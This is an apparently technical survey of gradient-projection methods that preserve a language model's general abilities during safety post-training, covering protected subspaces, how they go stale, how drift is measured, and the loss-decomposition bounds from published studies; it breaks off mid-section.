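# Tracking drifting capability directions during long alignment training runs

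## Protected directions and why they might move

Pretraining on a very large body of text gives a language model most of its knowledge and skill. Post-training then shapes its behavior, for example by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. One family of methods tries to prevent this by finding directions in the space of the model's weights along which a change would harm a chosen ability, then removing the part of each training update that lies along them. These directions are called protected directions, and together they span a protected subspace.

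A developer estimates the protected directions at one setting of the weights, but training then changes the weights. The directions that mattered at the start may not be the ones that matter a thousand steps later. Whether the developer must estimate them again, and how often, depends on how fast they rotate and how much harm an outdated estimate allows.

### Post-training and the alignment tax

Post-training has three common forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Its best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, an RL algorithm, samples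 a group of answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's credit by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Many developers run several of these stages in sequence.

The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be safer or better behaved. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. In that paper, training Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data with SFT and then DPO raised its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 56.59 to 99.87. The tax was heavy but very uneven across tests. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 67.28 to 43.25, while its score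 on the broad knowledge test MMLU fell only from 71.07 to 69.00 and its score on the science test GPQA rose by four points.

Researchers disagree about whether some tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax, and cites earlier work in which RL from human feedback reduced models' skill at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which adding a little safety data improved refusals with little downside, while excessive safety tuning led models to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. The uneven scores above fit this more cautious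 view better than the idea of a fixed loss.

Protected directions address only one cause of the tax, which is interference, where the update that improves safety also changes weights that an older ability depends on. Sun and colleagues name other possible causes, including poor data selection, badly calibrated refusals and optimizer settings. Projection would not fix those, even with up-to-date directions.

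### Removing a direction from an update

A model's weights, written as one long list, are a point in a space with billions of dimensions. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. Its gradient is the vector pointing in the direction the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way.

To protect an ability, a developer picks a small set of examples that represent it, called the reference data. The model's loss on these examples is the reference loss, and r is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the reference loss changes by approximately r·Δ, the inner product of the two vectors. When Δ is perpendicular to r, the inner product is zero, so the ability is safe to first order. This holds only for very small steps because the approximation leaves out curvature, which is how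 the gradient changes along the step.

Several reference sets give several gradients. All the combinations of these gradients form a subspace: a line for one gradient, a plane for two that point in different directions, and so on. An orthonormal basis U for the subspace is a set of mutually perpendicular vectors of length one that span it, stored as the columns of a matrix. For an alignment gradient g, the product Uᵀg gives the component of g along each basis vector, and U(Uᵀg) is the whole part of g that lies inside the subspace. Projection subtracts it:

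g − U(Uᵀg)

Sun and colleagues prove that, of all the directions perpendicular to the reference gradients, the negative of this vector reduces the alignment loss fastest.

Suppose a toy model with three weights has reference gradient r = (3, 4, 0) and alignment gradient g = (−2, −1, 2). Since r has length 5, the basis is the single vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A training step of size 0.01 changes the weights by −0.01g, or (0.02, 0.01, −0.02), and raises the reference loss by 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.10. Projection removes the part of g that lies along u. Because u·g = −2, this means subtracting −2u from g, which leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 2). The inner product of this vector with r is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so a step along it causes no first-order increase in the reference loss. The projected gradient keeps most of g, including all of its third component.

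Now suppose that training has moved the weights and the reference gradient has turned by only 11 degrees, to (3, 4, −1). If the alignment gradient is still g, an unprotected step would raise the reference loss by 0.12, and a step projected with the old u would raise it by 0.02. The old direction still prevents five sixths of the increase, but the remaining sixth recurs at every step, and a post-training run may have thousands of steps. Staleness is the gap between the directions in use and those that a new estimate would give at the current weights.

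Published methods differ in how often they estimate the protected subspace. Sun and colleagues re-estimate theirs every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in SFT, reasoning that the local geometry can shift as training progresses. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, compute theirs once, from the original model, and keep it for the whole RL run. A shorter refresh interval, the number of steps between two estimates, takes more computation, since every refresh in Sun and colleagues' method needs an extra backward pass through the model for each reference set.

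Refreshing cannot fix every error in the constraint. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes staleness from a mismatch between the reference data and the ability the developer cares about. A gradient just computed on unrepresentative examples is fresh but still protects the wrong thing.

### Measuring how far a subspace has moved

Comparing two subspaces by their basis matrices can mislead, because one subspace has many bases. Flipping the sign of a column of U, for example, changes the matrix but not the subspace. Principal angles, as defined by Ye and Lim (2014) in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, avoid this problem. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular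 to those already chosen. Two r-dimensional subspaces have r principal angles, all between 0 and 90 degrees.

Computing the principal angles doesn't require a search. If U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of the small matrix UᵀV, and standard software computes these directly. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in three dimensions. One plane contains the first and second coordinate axes, and the other contains the first axis and the vector (0, 1/2, √3/2). The singular values are 1 and 1/2, so the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the first axis and tilt apart around it.

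A list of angles is awkward to report, so researchers condense it. The chordal distance is

√(2r − 2 Σ cos θᵢ)

where the sum runs over all r angles. It is zero for identical subspaces and reaches its maximum, √(2r), when every direction of one is perpendicular to every direction of the other. For the two tilted planes it is √(4 − 3) = 1, half of the maximum of 2. *On the sensitivity of the subspace predictor to behavioral perturbations* (2026) includes a proof of what the formula means: it is the smallest possible distance between the two basis matrices once one of them has been rotated, within its own subspace, to match the other as well as it can. The name is not standard. Ye and Lim call this formula the Procrustes distance and reserve "chordal" for √(Σ sin² θᵢ), whereas *The Geometry of Algorithms with Orthogonality Constraints* lists it as the "chordal Frobenius-norm" distance. Numbers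 from different papers are comparable only after a check of the formula.

Energy captured depends on a particular gradient as well as a subspace. It is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the subspace, ‖U(Uᵀg)‖² / ‖g‖². In the toy model, the vector u captures 4/9, or about 44 percent, of the squared length of the alignment gradient g.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose an old subspace has ten perpendicular directions, and a new one keeps nine of them and replaces the tenth with a direction perpendicular to all ten. Nine principal angles are then 0 degrees and one is 90.

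| Measure | Value | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest principal angle | 90° | 90° | 100% |
| Mean principal angle | 9° | 90° | 10% |
| Chordal distance | 1.41 | 4.47 | 32% |

The same change looks total when measured by the largest angle but slight when measured by the mean. Whether the old subspace still protects the ability depends on where the current reference gradient lies, which none of the three figures shows. If the gradient lies within the nine shared directions, the old basis captures all of its energy and no protection is lost. If it spreads evenly over the ten directions of the new subspace, the old basis captures 90 percent. If it points along the new subspace's one unshared direction, the old basis captures none of it and the protection is gone, even though the mean angle is only 9 degrees.

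The more of the reference gradient's energy the old basis captures, the less harm a projected update can do. Suppose the old basis captures a share γ of the energy of the current reference gradient r. An update Δ perpendicular to that basis can interact only with the part of r that the basis misses, so the first-order change in the reference loss is at most √(1 − γ) × ‖r‖ × ‖Δ‖. Because of the square root, γ must be very close to 1 for this bound to be tight enough to offer strong protection. In the toy model, the old direction captures 25/26 of the new reference gradient's energy, about 96 percent, yet a projected step can still do up to a fifth of the harm of the worst unprotected step of the same length. At 99 percent, it can still do up to a tenth.

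The chordal distance can also be large when the old basis still captures most of a gradient's energy. Thomas (2026) notes in *No Subspace to Track* that many principal angles can stay small while a tail of angles near 90 degrees dominates the chordal distance. For example, if twenty of a hundred directions stay fixed and eighty are replaced by perpendicular ones, the chordal distance is 89 percent of its maximum. But if 95 percent of a gradient's energy lies in the twenty fixed directions, the old basis still captures at least that much. A large reported rotation may therefore matter little, and part of it may be noise in the estimates.

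Papers use different summary measures. Thomas reports the chordal distance, while *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports the mean principal angle. A reader who compares their figures directly could see a contradiction where none exists.

### Four objects that can turn independently

Claims that "the subspace" is stable or unstable often concern different subspaces. Four objects are easy to confuse.

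The gradient of the alignment objective drives training. It depends on the safety data and the training method, so it can change abruptly when a developer switches from SFT to DPO. Thomas studied this general kind of gradient, that of whatever loss the model is training on, though mostly in models learning from ordinary text. The work used GaLore, an optimizer that saves memory by keeping only the part of each gradient that lies inside a subspace of its leading directions. Capability protection instead discards the part inside the subspace. The rapid turnover in GaLore's subspace suggests caution in estimating many directions from one batch of data, but it doesn't measure how fast a reference gradient turns.

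The gradient of the reference loss comes from different data. It is the gradient that appears in the first-order guarantee and that Sun and colleagues estimate. Its direction can change even though the reference examples stay fixed, because the model's errors on those examples change with the weights.

The leading singular directions of a weight matrix can be computed without any data. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called the singular value. The leading directions belong to the pieces with the largest singular values. Some methods protect these directions, including the one in *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025). *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared weights before and after post-training and found that RL barely rotated the leading directions, while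 SFT rotated them substantially more. The rotations were also small in models trained with DPO and in models trained by RL to act as agents.

The argument that Zhu and colleagues give does not show that reference gradients also stay fixed under RL. They bound the rotation by the size of the weight change divided by the gap between the weight matrix's last leading singular value and the next one down. A reference gradient is a different matrix with its own singular values, and it depends on every layer of the network.

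The activation subspace is spanned by the inputs a layer receives when the model processes the reference data. Niu and colleagues put these inputs in the columns of a matrix K and require each update Δ to the layer's weights to satisfy ΔK = 0, which leaves the layer's outputs on the reference data unchanged. For a single layer, this condition is stronger than the first-order guarantee because it holds for steps of any size, as long as the inputs stay the same. If every trainable part of the network preserved its outputs exactly, the inputs to later layers would also stay the same, and K would never become stale. In practice, Niu and colleagues block only the input directions whose strength exceeds a small threshold, so the outputs can still change somewhat, and these changes can accumulate.

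*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows that, for a fully connected layer, the gradient on an example is the layer's input multiplied by an error signal from the layers above. The reference gradient therefore always lies within the span of the reference inputs. But the error signal can change while the inputs do not, so the gradient can change direction within a fixed activation subspace.

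*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these objects in one method. The method takes the singular directions of the weights as candidates for training. It uses the gradient on the new task to estimate how much the model would gain from changing each candidate, and activation statistics from general text to estimate how much the model would forget. It computes all three from the weights before fine-tuning on a task begins, then keeps the selection fixed until that task ends.

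## How protected directions are estimated and enforced

Projection came to alignment from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) trained small image classifiers on one task, stored 200 gradients of the network's outputs on that task, and removed the part of each later update that lay in their span. After five tasks the network still classified 79.5 percent of first-task images correctly, against 60.6 percent with ordinary training. They assumed the old data would no longer be available, so they used the stored gradients to approximate current ones, and they found that large learning rates degraded the method by making this approximation inaccurate. Two years later, gradient projection memory replaced the stored gradients with directions taken from each layer's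 inputs. *LibContinual* (2025) describes Adam-NSCL, which confines updates to the directions in which the old inputs are weakest. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that with such methods each new task leaves a smaller subspace for learning the next, and that the methods work poorly when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. Overlap is likely in alignment because safety prompts and general prompts are both ordinary language.

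### Reference gradients

The method of Sun and colleagues, OGPSA, protects the gradients of a few reference losses. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set. The main experiments used two sets of 200 examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Turn the gradients into perpendicular unit vectors by the Gram-Schmidt procedure. Scale the first gradient to length one, subtract from the second its part along the first, and scale what remains. If almost nothing remains, drop the second gradient, because it adds no new direction.
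3. At each training step, project the safety gradient with these vectors and move the weights against the result.
4. After K steps, discard the vectors and return to step 1.

With two reference sets, the protected subspace has at most two dimensions in a space of seven or eight billion.

Sun and colleagues' proposition that the projected step is the steepest allowed descent has a short proof. Let v be any unit vector perpendicular to the reference gradients, and split the safety gradient g into a part g∥ inside the protected subspace and a part g⊥ outside it. Since v is perpendicular to g∥, the safety loss changes along v at the rate g·v = g⊥·v. The minimum of this rate is −‖g⊥‖, reached when v points opposite to g⊥. Projection therefore gives up no more safety progress than the constraint requires. The proof assumes current reference gradients and a plain gradient step. Between refreshes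 the reference gradients are up to K − 1 steps old, so Sun and colleagues say the constraint holds only "up to refresh lag and stochastic gradient noise".

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 safety examples, using refusals written by GPT-4o-mini as the desired answers. SFT ran for three epochs and DPO for one, both with a batch size of 128. These runs were short, at about 234 steps of SFT and 78 of DPO, so the method rebuilt its basis only about eight times during SFT and about sixteen times during DPO.

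The table gives the scores after SFT followed by DPO, with and without projection. The first four tests measure refusal of harmful requests. The others cover short factual questions (SimpleQA), science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), general helpfulness (HHH) and robustness to altered inputs (AdvGLUE).

| Test | Llama: start | Llama: unprotected | Llama: projected | Qwen: start | Qwen: unprotected | Qwen: projected |
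|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.50 | 87.00 | 91.50 | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 |
| WildChat | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 |
| Stereotype | 89.85 | 72.61 | 88.12 | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| StrongReject | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
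| IFEval | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| HHH | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |

Projection helped instruction following most, recovering 60 percent of the loss on Llama and nearly all of it on Qwen. But with projection, Llama refused fewer of the toxic WildChat requests than it did after unprotected training, and Qwen's MMLU score fell below that of the unprotected run. Mixing 10,000 general examples into Llama's safety data gave better scores than projection on SimpleQA, GPQA, IFEval and AdvGLUE, but it left the model much less safe, with a StrongReject score of 75.73.

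Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the average gain across ten tests from 19.74 to 32.98 percent on Llama and from 33.98 to 42.74 percent on Qwen. Averaging each test's percentage change from the starting model reproduces all four figures. This formula gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. Llama began at 1.90 on SimpleQA, so the three-point difference between the unprotected and projected runs counts as 158 percent. Without SimpleQA, the average gain on Llama would be 28.6 percent with projection and 31.4 percent without it. On Qwen, projection would still lead, by 48.5 percent to 47.1. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores, which support the narrower claim that projection preserves instruction following and robustness well, with somewhat worse refusal results on Llama.

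The choice of reference data affects the result, though not always predictably. In DPO on Qwen, protecting only the helpfulness gradient gave 88.74 on HHH and 1.94 on SimpleQA, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient gave 87.54 and 3.17. Protecting both gave 90.68 and 3.35. In these runs, each gradient mainly protected the ability it represented. But when Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school math problems during SFT, the math gradient protected factual recall almost as well as a truthfulness gradient. SimpleQA was 3.44 with the math gradient, 3.70 with the truthfulness gradient, and 0.79 without protection.

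The method lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although the reference examples increased the number of tokens processed by only about a tenth. Most of the extra time therefore probably went into storing and projecting vectors with one entry per model parameter, and little of it into the refreshes.

### Layer inputs

Sun and colleagues also tested gradient projection memory on Qwen during SFT. It did about as well as their own method on MMLU (73.00 against 73.21) and slightly worse on IFEval (61.92 against 63.03), but scored only 1.06 on SimpleQA, against 3.61 for their method. Protecting layer inputs is thus a serious alternative, and Niu and colleagues adapted it to RL as NSPO.

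Each layer's input matrix K comes from running 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, math and code through the original model. K has d rows, where d is the width of the layer's input, and N columns, one for each token. Since N is far larger than d, the method uses the smaller d-by-d matrix KKᵀ, which has the same null space as Kᵀ. If KKᵀv = 0, then vᵀKKᵀv = ‖Kᵀv‖² = 0, so v is perpendicular to every recorded input.

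The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue is the total squared strength of the recorded inputs along its direction. Niu and colleagues discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.0005 and collect the rest in a matrix Û. During RL they replace each layer's gradient G with GÛÛᵀ, so the update can change the layer's response only to inputs along the directions in Û, where the recorded inputs have little strength.

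The method needs the threshold. Many thousands of token inputs will usually span all d dimensions, and then the only vector perpendicular to all of them is zero. With no tolerance, the layer could not learn anything. The threshold also limits the leak. If the layer's total change Δ over the whole run stays within the allowed directions uᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

‖ΔK‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ 0.0005 × ‖Δ‖²

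so the change in the layer's outputs, taken over all the recorded inputs together, is at most 0.022 times the length of Δ. Because Niu and colleagues compute Û only once, before training, the bound covers the sum of all steps as well as each one. It applies only to the inputs recorded at the start.

Other methods set the tolerance as a share of energy. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method for models that handle both images and text. The method protects enough directions to hold 99 percent of the energy of earlier tasks' inputs. As with gradients, the missing 1 percent of energy can correspond to an unprotected part a tenth as long as the input.

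Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 safety prompts, using a safety classifier as the reward. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 7.50 to 0.18 percent on Llama and from 13.83 to 0.50 percent on Qwen. On SORRY-Bench, a harder test, it fell from 34.15 to 16.81 percent on Llama and from 41.88 to 19.54 percent on Qwen. Some competing methods did better on SORRY-Bench. For example, W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, reached 15.00 percent on Qwen, but it also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school math, from 81.65 to 57.85.

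General abilities barely changed on Qwen, where no score on the seven capability tests fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama's GSM8K score rose by about a point, but its win rate on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval fell from 96.15 to 93.23 percent. BFPO, a method that trains on helpfulness data as well as safety data, beat NSPO on six of the seven capability tests on Llama, but 4.16 percent of HarmBench requests still succeeded against it.

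The exact threshold made little difference when Niu and colleagues compared 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 on Qwen, even though raising the threshold a hundredfold makes the bound on the leak ten times looser. GSM8K scores were 82.02, 81.17 and 82.18, respectively, and MMLU scores differed by less than 0.1. As the threshold tightened, the success rate of harmful requests rose slightly on SORRY-Bench, from 21.14 to 22.95 percent, but fell on ALERT, another safety test, from 1.17 to 0.67 percent. In the same study, RL with no constraint damaged general ability. These results suggest that the damage occurs through strong input directions, which all three thresholds protect.

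### Leading singular directions of the weights

A third approach needs no reference data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, protect the eight strongest input directions and the eight strongest output directions of each linear layer, which they compute once from the starting weights. If the columns of Ψ are the input directions and those of Φ the output directions, every change Δ to the layer must satisfy

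ΔΨ = 0 and ΦᵀΔ = 0

The first condition preserves the layer's response to the protected inputs. The second prevents the change from adding anything along the protected output directions.

Yang and colleagues enforce these conditions without projecting gradients. They write the layer's total change, up to a scaling constant, as

(I − ΦΦᵀ) L R (I − ΨΨᵀ)

where L and R are small trainable matrices and I is the identity matrix. Without the two outer factors, this would be LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model cheaply by learning a low-rank change to its weights. With them, every possible value of L and R satisfies the constraint, whatever the optimizer does.

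This construction also prevents the protected directions from rotating. Let ψ be a protected input direction, φ the matching output direction and σ its strength, so that W₀ψ = σφ for the starting weights W₀. Since Δψ = 0, the trained weights also satisfy (W₀ + Δ)ψ = σφ, and the same argument works for the transposed matrix. ψ and φ therefore remain an exact pair of singular directions with strength σ. Refreshing the protected directions with a new decomposition at any later step would usually return the same ones, unless training had made some other direction stronger than the weakest protected one.

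That stability is of little use unless the directions carry the abilities a developer wants to keep. Yang and colleagues describe the directions as a structural proxy and state that preserving a layer's response to them does not guarantee that the whole model keeps its abilities. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the constraint removes only 0.4 percent of the dimensions available for training.

The retention experiment measured tool use and coding after Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B were trained on math with RL. Standard GRPO cut the tool-use score by 5.81 points on Qwen and 14.97 on GLM, while GCPO raised it by about one point on each. GRPO with ordinary LoRA of the same rank and no protected directions also avoided the loss, gaining 0.16 and 0.67 points, so low-rank training alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard GRPO. GCPO's lead over LoRA was larger on coding, at 2.94 and 1.43 points,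 but the coding test had only 17 problems, so one problem was worth almost six points.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a softer constraint that penalizes changes among the leading directions. It adds λ‖UᵀΔV‖² to the training loss, where Δ is the change in the weights, U and V hold the 768 leading output and input directions of the original weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages only changes that map a leading input direction to a leading output direction, while GCPO also forbids changes that involve a leading direction on just the input or just the output side.

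The penalty is justified by the fact that a model that already performs an ability well has a small reference gradient, so most of the harm comes from moving along directions in which the loss curves sharply. Finding those directions in a large model takes a lot of compute, and the leading singular directions serve as a rough substitute that takes much less. In the first attention layer of three models, a block of leading directions making up 5 percent of the matrix contained about 20 percent of the gradient energy used to measure curvature, which is four times its proportional share but still leaves out most of the energy.

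The penalty reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. After training on math solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's average score on six general tests fell from 47.32 to 41.12 with ordinary SFT and to 42.76 with the penalty, so the penalty prevented about a quarter of the loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, it prevented about half of a much smaller loss. Llama-3.1-8B improved on these tests with or without the penalty. All three models scored slightly higher on math with the penalty.

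Neither of these methods updates its directions during training. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces NuSA-CL, which updates its directions once per task. The method decomposes the current weights, trains only in their weakest directions, merges the result into the weights and repeats this for the next task. Recomputing is useful even if no old direction has rotated, because training on a task strengthens directions that used to be weak, and a later decomposition can then protect what the model has just learned.

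### Why exact activation constraints do not go stale

If every layer's change satisfies ΔK = 0 exactly and training leaves the embeddings alone, the reference inputs K never become stale. The first layer's inputs are the embeddings of the reference tokens, so they stay the same. Its outputs are (W + Δ)K = WK, the same as before, so the next layer's inputs also stay the same, and the argument repeats for each later layer. *KUDA* (2026), which presents a method for making a model forget chosen knowledge, proves the single-layer step.

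If the parameters of the operations between the layers also stay fixed, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the model's final predictions. A developer who recorded K again after a thousand steps would get the same matrix and the same allowed directions.

A reference gradient can change direction even under these ideal conditions. For one layer, the gradient is EKᵀ, and the error signals E depend on the weights of later layers, which can change during training.

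A two-layer network shows the effect. Let the input be (1, 0), let the first layer be the identity matrix, and let the second layer compute a single output with weights (1, 1). The hidden activations are (1, 0) and the output is 1. If the target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the first layer's gradient is a matrix whose first column is (1, 1) and whose second column is zero. Adding (0, 2) to the second layer's weights changes them to (1, 3). This change is perpendicular to the hidden activations, so the constraint allows it, and every activation and the loss stay the same. But the first column of the first layer's gradient also becomes (1, 3), which turns the gradient by about 27 degrees.

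This rotation does not weaken an activation constraint. In the example, the constraint lets the first layer change only in its second column, which multiplies an input of zero, so any allowed change is perpendicular to the gradient both before and after the rotation. In general, the inner product of the gradient EKᵀ with a change Δ equals the inner product of E with ΔK, which is zero for every E if ΔK = 0. An activation constraint therefore keeps changes perpendicular to every gradient the layer could have on those inputs, without requiring knowledge of the current one.

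Farajtabar and colleagues removed one source of rotation in the protected directions by storing the gradients of the network's outputs instead of the gradient of its loss. The loss gradient is a sum of the output gradients weighted by the current errors, so it changes whenever the errors do. It also nearly vanishes on examples the model already fits well, where it gives little information about what to protect. Output gradients avoid both problems but still change with the weights of later layers.

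Activation constraints are stable, but they leave less room to learn than gradient constraints do. Two reference gradients block only two of the billions of directions in weight space, whereas protecting one input direction of a layer blocks as many weight directions as the layer has outputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, protecting 1,000 input directions removes about four million dimensions, almost a quarter of the layer's total.

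### What breaks the exact case

No practical method meets the condition exactly, and the threshold is one reason. Small changes in one layer's outputs give the next layer new inputs that its constraint does not cover, so errors can grow with depth as well as over time. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that image classifiers trained with Adam-NSCL, which also uses an approximate null space, lost an average of 2.98 to 7.19 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, depending on the benchmark. Those models learned at least ten tasks in sequence, so the figures don't carry over directly to one alignment run.

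The guarantee also covers only the recorded inputs, so it doesn't protect an ability that relies on directions in which those inputs are weak. Niu and colleagues' ablations suggest that this gap was small in their runs. Qwen scored 83.17 on GSM8K when they computed the allowed directions from code examples alone, and 82.94 when they used math examples. Different kinds of text apparently share most of their strong input directions, at least for these tests.

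Text that the model writes itself is harder to cover. Niu and colleagues record inputs on a fixed set of examples, but a model answering a question also reads its own earlier words. Even if training perfectly preserved its predictions on the question, the answer could soon contain passages unlike anything in the reference set. Once a small change in the predictions leads to a different word, all later inputs differ too, and this can happen at many points in a long chain of reasoning.

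Finally, the optimizer can undo the projection. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's update separately, which can turn an allowed direction into a forbidden one. For example, (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but if Adam halves the second entry, the result, (1, −0.5), is not. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can also violate the constraint, though at Niu and colleagues' settings it shrinks them by only about one part in a hundred million per step. GCPO avoids both problems by building the constraint into its representation of the weights. Ma and colleagues dealt with the rescaling by projecting the step after Adam had computed it. Their models still lost old skills while satisfying the constraint, because the stored gradients no longer matched the current ones.

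## How a stale constraint lets capability loss grow

Ma and colleagues explain how a model can lose an old skill even though every update satisfies the constraint. They split the change in the skill's loss into four terms. The projection controls one, and refreshing the constraint more often removes another, staleness. The other two depend on the reference data and the step size.

### Four terms in the change of the loss

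Let L be the loss on the ability the developer wants to keep, and Q the reference loss that stands in for L during training. Let θₜ be the weights before step t, and uₜ the realized update, which is the total change to the weights at that step, including the effects of the optimizer, weight decay and any projection. The cached gradient hₜ is the gradient of Q from the last refresh.

For one step, Taylor's theorem gives

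L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = ∇L(θₜ)·uₜ + cₜ

where cₜ is the part of the change that the linear approximation leaves out. The projection uses hₜ instead of the current gradient of L, so Ma and colleagues write the current gradient as hₜ plus two corrections:

∇L(θₜ) = hₜ + [∇L(θₜ) − ∇Q(θₜ)] + [∇Q(θₜ) − hₜ]

Call the first bracket aₜ and the second sₜ. Substituting and adding up all T steps gives

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σ (hₜ·uₜ + aₜ·uₜ + sₜ·uₜ + cₜ)

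This is an exact identity for any twice-differentiable loss and any optimizer.

| Term | Formula | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached constraint | hₜ·uₜ | Projection |
| Mismatch | aₜ·uₜ | More representative reference data |
| Staleness | sₜ·uₜ | More frequent refreshing |
| Finite-step remainder | cₜ | Smaller steps |

Sun and colleagues' projection sets the cached term to zero if nothing alters the update afterwards. Ma and colleagues' one-sided constraint removes the part of an update along hₜ only when that part would raise the reference loss, so the cached term can be negative, which lowers the loss.

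The mismatch term compares two gradients at the same weights, so refreshing cannot remove it. More representative examples can narrow the gap between the gradients, but they do so by changing the protected loss.

Staleness is the change in the gradient of the reference loss as the weights move away from where the gradient was last computed. It is zero at the first step after a refresh and can grow as training continues. In the three-weight example from the first section, s = (0, 0, −1). Its inner product with the projected step, (0.008, −0.006, −0.02), is 0.02, which equals the increase in loss that projecting with the old direction failed to prevent. The same thing happens in language models. At one step of a Mistral-7B run, Ma and colleagues' projection cut the update's inner product with the cached gradient to 0.0000000027, but its inner product with a fresh gradient on the same examples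 was 0.113.

The remainder comes from the curvature of the loss L along the step. For a short step u, it is about ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. If the loss curves upward along the step, the remainder is positive even when the gradient is up to date.

The projection doesn't control the last three terms. Each can have either sign, so an outdated or unrepresentative constraint doesn't always do harm.

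Errors in the cached gradient can also let capability loss grow. If the computed gradient differs from the true one by a vector e, a step u that satisfies the computed constraint can still raise the loss by up to ‖e‖ × ‖u‖. Sun and colleagues compute each reference gradient on a small random batch, so each refresh replaces one sampling error with another.

### The refresh-length bound

Ma and colleagues bound the harm from staleness and the remainder by assuming that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, for some smoothness constant β. To keep the derivation simple, suppose also that the reference loss equals the loss of interest, every step has length ℓ, and the projection makes every cached inner product zero.

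After j steps since the last refresh, the weights have moved by at most jℓ, so the cached gradient is wrong by at most βjℓ. The next step can then raise the loss by at most βjℓ² through staleness. The remainder adds at most βℓ²/2 at every step. If r is the number of updates between refreshes, the total over one such block is at most

βℓ²(0 + 1 + … + (r − 1)) + rβℓ²/2 = βr²ℓ²/2

The squared lengths of the r steps add up to rℓ². The block's limit is therefore βr/2 times that sum, and adding the blocks together gives the simplest form of the bound:

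L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) ≤ βr Σ‖uₜ‖² / 2

Ma and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for steps of unequal length. Staleness accounts for (r − 1)/r of the bound. This fraction is 4/5 in DPO and 29/30 in SFT at the refresh intervals Sun and colleagues chose.

If all steps are the same length, the bound equals β/2 times the distance the weights travel between refreshes times the total distance they travel. The distance between refreshes therefore matters more than the number of steps. A developer who halves the step length and takes twice as many steps can also double the number of steps between refreshes without loosening the bound.

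Refreshing helps more in a longer run. If the developer never refreshes, r is the length of the whole run, so doubling the run quadruples the bound. With a fixed refresh interval, doubling the run only doubles the bound.

The full version allows for imperfect constraints and imperfect reference data:

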